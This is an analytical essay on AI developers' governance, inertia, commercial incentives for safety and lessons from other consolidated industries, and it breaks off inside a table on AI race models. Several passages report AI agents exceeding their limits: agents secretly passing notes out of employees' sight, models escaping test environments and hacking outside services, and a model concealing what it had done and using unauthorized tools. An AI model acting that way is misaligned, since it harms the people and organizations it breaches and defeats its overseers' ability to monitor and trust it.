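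Hannan and Freeman saw inertia as a by-product of selection, but Anthropic's founders deliberately built some into the company before they sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes rules that make the company's goals and authority structure hard to change but leave managers free to change its technology and products.

The older part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

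The newer part is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven founders and carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The founders had divided their ownership about equally, so each would have had only a small say without this share, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The share keeps outside investors from outvoting them. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest suppliers, hold 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote.

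| Board seats | Who chooses | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | No one |
| 1 | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, then employees by vote |
| 3 | Shareholders, with 50.1% for the founders | The other shareholders cannot win if the founders agree |

Who has a majority depends on the fourth trust seat. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the founders to control the nominating committee. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), the employees decide if the committee rejects the trust's choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on one seat, while OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to influence who sat on the board.

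The founders' protection depends on their agreeing with one another. If they can't form a majority, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so a proposal the public backed 60 to 40 would pass. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Companies have often used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, because a buyer normally needs two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

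The trust's share has no expiry date, but people have long disputed whether others can abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch objected before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found only one way to convert the trust's share under the charter then in force, and it required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. Any other way to abolish the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Stokel-Walker describes the structure in the prospectus as very hard to change without agreement from several parties.

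Protecting a goal does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. The trust can elect and remove directors but cannot make day-to-day decisions, and the prospectus is unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. If the trust used its powers against the founders' wishes, employees could threaten to leave, which is what defeated OpenAI's board. The structure took effect only with the share sale, completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), so it has not yet faced a serious dispute.

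### Speed and inertia

OpenAI's record suggests that it changes its models readily but its goals and authority much less so. People who work in AI might reasonably say that companies which replace their main product every few months can't be inert, but that argument applies mainly to the models.

| Feature of OpenAI | Changes since 2015 | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 within twelve months of 2024–25 | A few months |
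| Source of revenue | Programmers (2020), consumers (2022), advertisers (2026) | Two to three years |
| Authority | Capped-profit company (2019), new board (2023), public benefit corporation (2025) | Two to five years |
| Stated goal | Shorter wording in the filing for 2024 | One notable change in a decade |

Releasing a new model usually doesn't change a developer's core features, because mostly the same people train it with similar methods on the same kinds of chips. Similarly, a newspaper can print new stories every day for fifty years while keeping the same owners, departments and purpose. Frequent releases are a routine, and according to inertia theory, strong routines make an organization harder to change.

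OpenAI still alters its authority structure more often than most old companies. But Hannan and Freeman measured inertia relative to how fast the environment changes, and AI developers' environment changes very fast. At the rate of decline given earlier, the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 2,000-fold in three years, roughly the time between OpenAI's changes to its authority structure. Falling prices don't by themselves require a new board or legal form. Models that can do most of a researcher's work might require one, and a structure that takes years to negotiate could then be badly out of date.

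AI could also reduce the time spent reorganizing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90 percent of the code on most of the company's teams. Suppose a change affects engineering, sales, legal work and hiring for three months each, or twelve department-months in the model by Hannan, Pólos and Carroll. If AI cut the engineering time to one month, the total would fall to ten, only a sixth less. If it cut the time to one month in every department, the total would fall to four.

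AI probably speeds up changes in products and technology far more than changes in goals or authority, and it would help least with changes of authority. OpenAI's last restructuring took ten months because the company had to negotiate with two attorneys general, Microsoft and other investors, not because of delays in engineering. AI-written code may also make some changes riskier, because staff who have not read the code will find it harder to predict which other systems a change will affect.

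### Developers that left

Most of these examples come from developers that survived, so they make change look safer than it may be. OpenAI could rely on Microsoft's money during its crisis, and Meta could pay for a failed model with advertising revenue. A start-up with six months of cash might not survive either disruption, and if it closed before releasing anything, few people would hear of it.

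The six exits among the developers founded from 2021 to 2023 don't correct this bias. At 01.AI and Baichuan, giving up frontier training was both the core change and the exit, so counting them as evidence that change is dangerous would be circular. Inflection changed its business only after losing most of its staff, and Elon Musk chose both of xAI's mergers. To estimate how dangerous change is, researchers would need to compare start-ups that changed a core feature with start-ups of similar size and funding that did not, including any that closed before they became known.

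## Must an AI developer be safe to survive?

Hannan and Freeman expected selection to favour reliable and accountable organizations. An AI developer could be both and still be dangerous. Its coding agent might finish nearly every task on time, and the company might document every test it ran, yet one of its models might have a small chance each year of seriously harming people who had never used it. Customers would notice a faulty service within hours, but this risk could go unnoticed for years.

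When people call a company reliable, they may mean that its service works, that it can explain its decisions, or that it is unlikely to cause a disaster. Only the last of these is safety, and an AI developer can probably survive for a long time without being very safe.

### Who rewards safety

The groups a developer depends on want different things from it. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

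| Group | A service that works | Good accounts of decisions | A low chance of rare, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Strongly | Often, to satisfy their own lawyers and auditors | Mostly if the harm could reach them |
| Consumers | Strongly | Rarely | Rarely, until an accident happens |
| Investors | Through revenue | Strongly, especially around a listing | If it threatens their money |
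| Staff | Through the value of their shares | Somewhat | Some care a great deal, and a few resign over it |
| Cloud suppliers | Through demand for computing power | Through contracts | If it threatens their own systems |
| Governments as buyers | Strongly | Strongly | Varies, and may conflict with what they want to use a model for |

Staff are probably the group most willing to reward safety for its own sake. But OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake when they forced Sam Altman's return in 2023, and it is hard to know how they would choose between safety and the value of their shares.

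Safety and reliability overlap. An agent that goes beyond its instructions might delete a customer's files or write to the wrong people, so customers have their own reasons to want a well-behaved one. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". One test gave models a very hard or impossible task to see whether they would overstep their limits. An earlier model without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

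Tests like this are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. An agent that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks would have a 97 percent chance of completing a 300-task test without overstepping. If customers then gave it ten million tasks a day, it would overstep about 1,000 times daily. Most of these cases might be harmless, but neither the test nor an ordinary customer's experience would give much warning of the worst ones.

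### How rare harm affects survival

Suppose an industry starts with equal numbers of careful and careless firms. Each year, a careful firm has a 0.5 percent chance of an accident that destroys it, and a careless firm has a 2 percent chance. After five years, 97.5 percent of the careful firms and 90.4 percent of the careless ones are left, so careful firms make up 51.9 percent of the survivors. Selection has raised their share by only about two percentage points, even though a careless firm is four times as likely to be destroyed in any given year.

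Care also costs money, because testing takes staff and computing power, and delays give customers time to go elsewhere. If care raises a firm's yearly chance of commercial failure from 10 to 12 percent, careful firms end up with 49.1 percent of the survivors. Even a rise to 11.4 percent would cancel their advantage.

So far every accident has destroyed the firm that caused it. If the harm falls on outsiders, the firm may well survive.

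| What an accident does to the firm | Careful share if care costs nothing | Careful share if care raises commercial failure from 10% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Always destroys it | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| Destroys it one time in ten | 50.2% | 47.4% |
| Never destroys it | 50.0% | 47.2% |

In the last row, careless firms cause four times as many accidents as careful ones but do better. Fines and lawsuits could move an industry towards the first row by making firms pay for harm to others.

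Selection eliminates unreliable firms much faster than it eliminates firms that are careless about accidents. In the earlier example of 100 firms, the dependable firms' share rose from half to three quarters in ten years. Careful firms would need about 72 years to make the same gain if accidents were the only thing eliminating their careless competitors.

Chance also matters more in a small population. With six careful and six careless developers, and none leaving for other reasons, there is a 47 percent chance that no fatal accident happens in five years. If one does, there is a one in five chance that it hits a careful developer, and investors might then wrongly conclude that being careful makes a developer less likely to survive.

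These results depend on fatal accidents being rare. If careless firms had a 10 percent chance of one each year, careful firms would make up about 60 percent of the survivors after five years, even with the extra commercial risk. But that industry would have had many disasters, and the public would have borne most of the damage. The arithmetic implies only that competition won't force managers to be careful, and they can still choose to be careful before anything goes wrong.

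### Good accounts and different practice

Sociologists had another reason to doubt that surviving organizations must be good at what they claim to do. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations gain support by adopting the departments, rules and programmes that society regards as proper. These make an organization look responsible, which brings in money and helps it survive, whether or not they improve its work.

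In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". Similarly, economic forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody reads them. If a plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they were prudent.

Official rules often get in the way of everyday work. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting practice differ from it. Such organizations try to avoid close inspection because it might reveal the gap. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value.

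Decoupling is easiest when outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't inspect what a school has taught someone nearly as easily. With an AI model, a customer can find out in an afternoon whether it writes good code, but can't measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. If Meyer and Rowan are right, we should expect AI developers to compete on how well their models work and to answer worries about catastrophe mainly with documents.

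Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought people who believe in an organization's official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things go well. They offered examples and hypotheses but did not test whether organizations with better accounts last longer.

OpenAI's record partly fits. OpenAI had published a safety framework in 2023. But *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its agents spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about, before some of the agents hacked another company in July 2026. OpenAI said it had been closely monitoring only its highest-risk work.

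The framework also committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In August OpenAI decided that the unreleased Astra had reached that level and paused parts of its training for two weeks, so the rule did not exist only for show.

Anthropic's record also fits the theory poorly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, and that it weakened this promise in February 2026. If the promise had been purely ceremonial, Anthropic could have kept the wording and ignored it. The change suggests that its managers expected people to hold them to it.

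### The cost of the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and four other services. Within weeks, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organizations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Mills reported that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

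The investigations were cheap for companies of this size. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July hack. OpenAI took in $15 million in revenue about every three hours that summer. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) describes a wider review in which OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations. The figure of $500,000 a day comes from a small news site and may be wrong, but a year at that rate would still cost less than half a percent of OpenAI's revenue.

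The effects on training were probably larger. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also expected its new safeguards to add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training. When the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, even a two-week pause noticeably reduces a leader's advantage.

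Some employees had resigned by 11 September, but there is little sign that customers left. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. Some customers may have left, but too few to give OpenAI spare capacity. Business customers could also respond without changing supplier. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advised them to limit how much their agents could do alone and to prepare for failures.

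Customers may still care about such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs within weeks of each other, and Cross reports that a Google model had also reached real systems from a test environment, so a customer who wanted one of the best models had no obvious supplier without such an incident. When an industry has only a few leading developers and they all have the same problem, even customers who care about safety can do little to reward it.

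### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. In internal tests, the model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done and, without asking permission, used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task.

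*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was also more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is one of the main things customers want from an agent, but it may also make the agent more likely to work around a barrier someone put there for a reason. A developer could therefore make its agent more reliable at finishing work and less safe at the same time.

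OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a product over its behaviour. But the decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for most start-ups. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol a day after the announcement (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*) and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

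Shelving the model may have slowed OpenAI's sales growth. By the lower estimates, its revenue run rate was flat that autumn, but competition from Anthropic or a shortage of computing power could also explain this.

It is just as hard to tell whether OpenAI acted to protect the public, its reputation or the quality of its service. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when developers were under pressure to show they could be responsible. A deceptive agent would also have annoyed paying customers.

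### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

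The Pentagon had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other power by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

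The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. In this view, a supplier that might limit its product is unreliable. A government that buys AI can thus penalize a developer for control over its models that other people would consider a safeguard.

However, the limits in dispute were fairly narrow. They concerned what a customer may do with Claude, not how likely Claude is to cause an accident. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the limits did not rule out using AI to help choose military targets. And if the California judge was right, at least part of the punishment was for Anthropic's speech. We therefore can't attribute the whole loss to the limits.

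Anthropic could afford the loss. Even if the contract had paid $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate in July. The ban on contractors' use may have cost more, but Anthropic's revenue still grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. A developer that earned half its revenue from defence would probably not have refused, and might not have survived if it had. If many developers came to depend on military customers, selection could favour those that set fewer limits.

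### Whether safety attracts customers

Anthropic is the best example for people who think safety helps a developer succeed commercially. Outside experts gave it the highest safety grade of any major developer in 2026, though only a C+, and it also had the most revenue. It may have grown partly because customers trusted its models more.

Anthropic's reputation for safety is a weak explanation for its recent success because the reputation came first. Anthropic also had the top grade in the first edition of the same index, in December 2024, when it earned about a fifth as much as OpenAI, so something else must explain most of the change since then. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which it weakened its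 promise to pause.

Success may also improve safety grades. Rich companies can hire more safety researchers and write more thorough reports. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that publishes the grades, told Krishan that the top three might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest". Companies also earn higher grades for transparency and published frameworks, so the grades partly measure how well a company explains what it does.

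Existing surveys of buyers ask about safety too loosely to be much help. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). When asked why they had moved to a new model, 46 percent mentioned security and safety, 44 percent price and 42 percent performance. These figures are too close to rank. More importantly, "security and safety" includes keeping the buyer's own data from leaking, which is probably what most companies had in mind. In a smaller survey in 2025, Menlo found that only 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, and it concluded that performance mattered most in choosing a model.

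A better survey would offer buyers two models with the same performance and price, one from a developer with a worse record of harming outsiders. Researchers could then raise the price of the safer developer's model until buyers switched. They could also vary whether the harm falls on the buyer or someone else. If buyers paid extra only to protect themselves, their choices would give developers little reward for preventing harm that doesn't already threaten their survival.

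## Did safety improve when other industries consolidated?

Fewer, larger developers might take more care even if customers don't demand it, because they would have more to lose from an accident. Researchers have looked for this effect in nuclear power, airlines, hospitals and banking. American reactors were at least as safe after larger companies bought them. Acquired hospitals were no safer, and patients liked them less. The main airline and banking studies examine profit rather than mergers, and suggest that companies are more careful when they have profits to protect, unless someone else will pay for the damage.

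### Nuclear power

For about forty years, regulated utilities ran America's nuclear reactors, and most utilities owned only one or two. From the late 1990s, they sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. By 2011, three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity (Davis and Wolfram 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*).

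Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing the reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. Hausman (2014) writes in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that the sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, mostly because they shut down less often and for less time.

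The likely reason is that a shutdown became expensive for the owner. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) puts the profit from one more hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant, so a month's shutdown would cost about $86 million. Utilities could pass much of that cost on to their customers, but the new owners' shareholders had to bear it.

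But the improvement in safety may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors of data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in a short comment. I think the evidence that the sales made reactors safer is weak, but there is no sign that the sales made them more dangerous, even though the reactors ran for more hours.

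None of this evidence measures the chance of a meltdown. Hausman assumed that reactors with fewer ordinary faults have a lower risk of disaster, and warned that the result might not hold without a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. An owner who expects to close a plant soon might also skip repairs.

The sales brought in new managers, exposed the reactors to market prices and moved them to owners with more reactors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of consolidation. Exposure to market prices probably mattered most, since a company with only one plant would also have lost about $120,000 for every hour the plant was idle.

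### Airlines and railways

Airlines provide better data on actual accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accident rates of 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986, allowing for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the improvement in safety over time. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4 percent lower. At early-1980s rates, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

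Rose also compared each airline with itself in more and less profitable years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents. The table shows these estimates as the effect of the same 7.6-point rise in margin.

| Size of airline | Change in accident rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 19% lower | 30% to 7% lower |
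| Medium | 13% lower | 21% to 4% lower |
| Large | 5% lower | 13% lower to 3% higher |

The intervals overlap, and in Rose's main model the differences between the groups could be due to chance. If the differences are real, a merger that rescued a struggling small airline might prevent accidents, but one that made a large airline richer would do little for safety. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to pay for safety in bad years, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, watches them more closely.

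A later study by Peter Madsen at Brigham Young University found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, the airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Accidents were apparently most likely when an airline was close to its goal, perhaps because small savings on safety could then decide whether it met the goal. Rose did not test for this pattern, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But if Madsen is right, we can't assume that more profit always means more safety.

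Neither study measured what happens after a merger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a broader review from Vicki Bier and colleagues, who looked at American airlines and railways and at British nuclear power after governments loosened economic controls. *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001) reports that they drew on more than 250 documents and on interviews with managers, regulators and unions. The NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* concludes that airlines and railways generally had better safety records afterwards, but that some mergers caused serious problems, especially badly planned ones. Reorganizing jobs and responsibilities quickly was dangerous in itself. Hannan and Freeman expected similar disruption from core changes, though here it endangered passengers and workers as well as the company.

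Railway safety improved most where it also helped the business. The railways spent five times as much on their tracks each year and halved their workforce. Safety improved in many respects, particularly those that depended on the condition of the track, but federal investigators named fatigue and understaffing as contributing factors in major accidents. Bier and colleagues deliberately looked for harmful effects, so their cases show how a merger can reduce safety but not how often that happens.

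### Hospitals

The best evidence on takeovers comes from American hospitals. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny, Landon and colleagues, 2020) compares 246 hospitals that other hospitals or hospital groups acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 hospitals in the same states that kept their owners. The comparison group excludes hospitals within five miles of an acquired one, because the merger might have affected them too. The table shows how much more or less the acquired hospitals had changed than the comparison group by the third year after acquisition.

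| Measure | Difference in change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ratings of their experience | 0.17 standard deviations worse | 0.26 to 0.07 worse |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission, per 1,000 patients | 0.3 fewer | 2.0 fewer to 1.4 more |
| Readmissions within 30 days, per 1,000 patients | 1.0 fewer | 5.3 fewer to 3.4 more |
| Use of recommended procedures | 0.22 standard deviations better | 0.05 to 0.38 better |

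The fall in patients' ratings would take an average hospital from the 50th to the 41st percentile. The better use of recommended procedures is weak evidence that acquisitions helped, because almost all of the improvement came before them. The results for deaths show no clear effect, but they make it unlikely that acquisitions prevented more than two deaths per 1,000 patients or caused more than one or two.

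The buyer's quality seems to have mattered. Most of the decline in patients' experience came from hospitals whose buyers already had poor ratings. If a takeover spreads the buyer's habits, consolidation among AI developers could improve or damage safety practice, depending on the buyer. Former xAI employees were already complaining about neglected safety when SpaceX took over the company, and nobody has shown that SpaceX handled safety any better.

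Takeovers may work better when the acquired organization lacks something essential. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang et al., 2021) found that deaths among heart-attack patients fell more at rural hospitals that merged than at those that stayed independent. Small rural hospitals often struggle to pay for specialists and equipment, which a larger group can supply. A small AI developer with no security team might similarly benefit from a takeover by a company that has one.

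### Banks

Banks are a useful comparison because their owners can take risks with other people's money. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition makes this worse. A bank's charter value is roughly what its future profits are worth to its owners, who lose them if the bank fails. Keeley argued that increased competition had reduced the charter values of American banks, leading them to hold less capital and make riskier investments. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on uninsured borrowing.

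Suppose a bank's owners have $10 million invested in it. They can take a gamble that earns them $20 million half the time and ruins the bank the other half, in which case depositors or their insurer bear any loss beyond the $10 million.

| Value of future profits | Chance of a rescue that preserves them | Owners' average result from gambling |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | Lose $5 million |
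| $4 million | None | Gain $3 million |
| $20 million | 75% | Gain $2.5 million |

If the bank's future profits are valuable enough, the owners should refuse the gamble. If competition reduces those profits to $4 million, they should accept it. But even with little competition, they should also accept it if they expect the government to rescue the bank and let them keep its future profits. Consolidation can therefore make banks more careful by making them more profitable, or less careful by making them too important to close.

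There is evidence for both effects. *Do "Too-Big-to-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk?* (Afonso, Santos and Traina, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2014) found that banks rated more likely to receive government support went on to have more bad loans. Lenders often do better than shareholders in rescues, and lenders who expect to be repaid have less reason to avoid a reckless bank. *Stealing Deposits* (Jaremski and Calomiris, 2017) found something similar in early twentieth-century America, where deposit insurance increased risk by removing the pressure that had restrained uninsured banks.

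### Conditions for safety, and whether AI developers meet them

Experience with many sites can help a company avoid repeating mistakes, but one mistake can also reach every site. In assessing the industry's consolidation, the NRC (2001) warned that centralizing emergency planning could strengthen it or create deficiencies at several plants at once. Suppose ten plants each write their own emergency procedure, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one procedure is flawed is about 40 percent, but the chance that all ten are is practically zero. If the plants share one procedure, the chance that all ten have the flaw is 5 percent.

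AI developers are an extreme case because millions of people use copies of the same model. When one customer reports a fault, the developer can learn from it and correct it for everyone, but a flaw that its tests miss also reaches everyone. Developers also replace their models quickly, so lessons from one model may not apply to the next. American reactors keep the same basic design for decades, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

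The leading developers have a lot of future income to protect, even though Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. At sales of $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would lose about $1.5 billion in sales if it had to withdraw its products for two weeks. A typical nuclear plant would lose about $40 million in profit if it shut down for the same time. By Keeley's reasoning, the potential loss should make OpenAI very careful, but only if an accident is likely to interrupt its sales, and the hacks of July 2026 did not interrupt them.

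Smaller developers may be more like the small airlines in Rose's study. A developer that is running out of money could spend less on testing and security without customers noticing, so consolidation might help by removing such developers. But large developers have financial targets too. Anthropic is now a listed company whose investors compare its results with forecasts, and in Madsen's study airlines were most dangerous when close to their targets.

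Reporting matters because nobody can punish a company for an accident they never hear about. American airlines can hardly hide an accident, which Rose defined as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages an aircraft. They can much more easily leave incidents unreported, which are hazards that stop short of such harm. In Rose's data, international flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the reported incidents expected from comparable domestic flights, probably in part because nobody could check. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which might mean that they had more hazards or that they reported them more honestly.

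We should expect the same problem with AI, where most legal duties to report serious incidents date only from 2025 or later. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious breaches in 2026, while most smaller developers disclosed few or none, either because they are safer or because they did not look for breaches. The definition of an AI accident is also unsettled. An agent that reads a file without permission might have done no harm or might have begun a serious attack.

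An inspector can find problems that a company would not report. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events.

The link held after many statistical controls, although longer reviews are not necessarily more thorough. Banking offers similar evidence. *Value Creation From the National Bank Charter* (Calomiris, 2020) notes that national banks have consistently failed less often than state-chartered ones, and that early observers gave stricter regulation as a reason. Calomiris was then an official at the agency that supervises national banks, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

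Safety regulators also need enough staff to keep up with a changing industry. The FAA lost staff and money around the time of airline deregulation and later found that it had too few people. Britain's nuclear inspectorate hired more staff before privatization. After problems with job cuts and contractors, it also began requiring companies to get its approval before making major organizational changes. The NRC stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, but no government does this at frontier AI developers. Outside evaluators can test a model but can't order a developer to withdraw it.

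The last condition is that the company must bear the losses. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell point out that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public, whereas the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl did enormous damage off the site. They calculated that reactors would be safer if owners paid insurance premiums based on each reactor's risk instead of a uniform rate. A frontier developer similarly loses from a fault that annoys its customers, but a catastrophe could do far more damage than the company is worth. If governments came to depend on two or three developers, those developers might also expect a rescue, as large banks do.

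### The closest comparison

Nuclear power is the closest of the four industries to frontier AI. Both have a few technically skilled operators whose ordinary faults hurt the operators themselves, but whose worst accidents would mostly harm other people. Researchers in both fields can count the ordinary faults but can only guess at the chance of a catastrophe. Hospitals are a better guide to what happens inside a developer after a takeover, and banks are a better guide to what happens when owners expect a rescue.

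The nuclear comparison fails in two ways. The sales took place under a regulator that already had decades of experience and could close a plant, so they are weak evidence about consolidation without such a regulator. Reactor operators also have little reason to hurry, because electricity from one plant is the same as electricity from another, and a plant that shuts down for repairs can sell to the same market when it reopens. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor's newer one.

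## Would fewer developers race less?

If competition makes developers reluctant to delay their models, an industry with fewer competitors might be more careful. Two mathematical models of AI races mostly support this idea, but in one of them the gap between the two strongest developers can matter more than the number of developers. A drawback of having fewer competitors is that companies without close rivals may become worse at their work.

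### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

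Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.7. Their scores are 0.2 and −0.1, so the stronger team wins, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.3, its score rises to 0.3 and it wins instead, but the chance of disaster is now 70 percent.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes each team chooses the best safety level for itself given what the others choose, and this choice depends on what the teams know.

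- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but it adds risk in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. With more teams there are fewer such races, so cutting safety costs less.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by e(n − 1) + 1, again up to a limit of 1. Stronger teams are more careful.
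- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the same limit.

The last rule keeps the second team from trying to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected value of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

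The table uses these formulas with μ = 1, which means that complete safety sets a team back by the full gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
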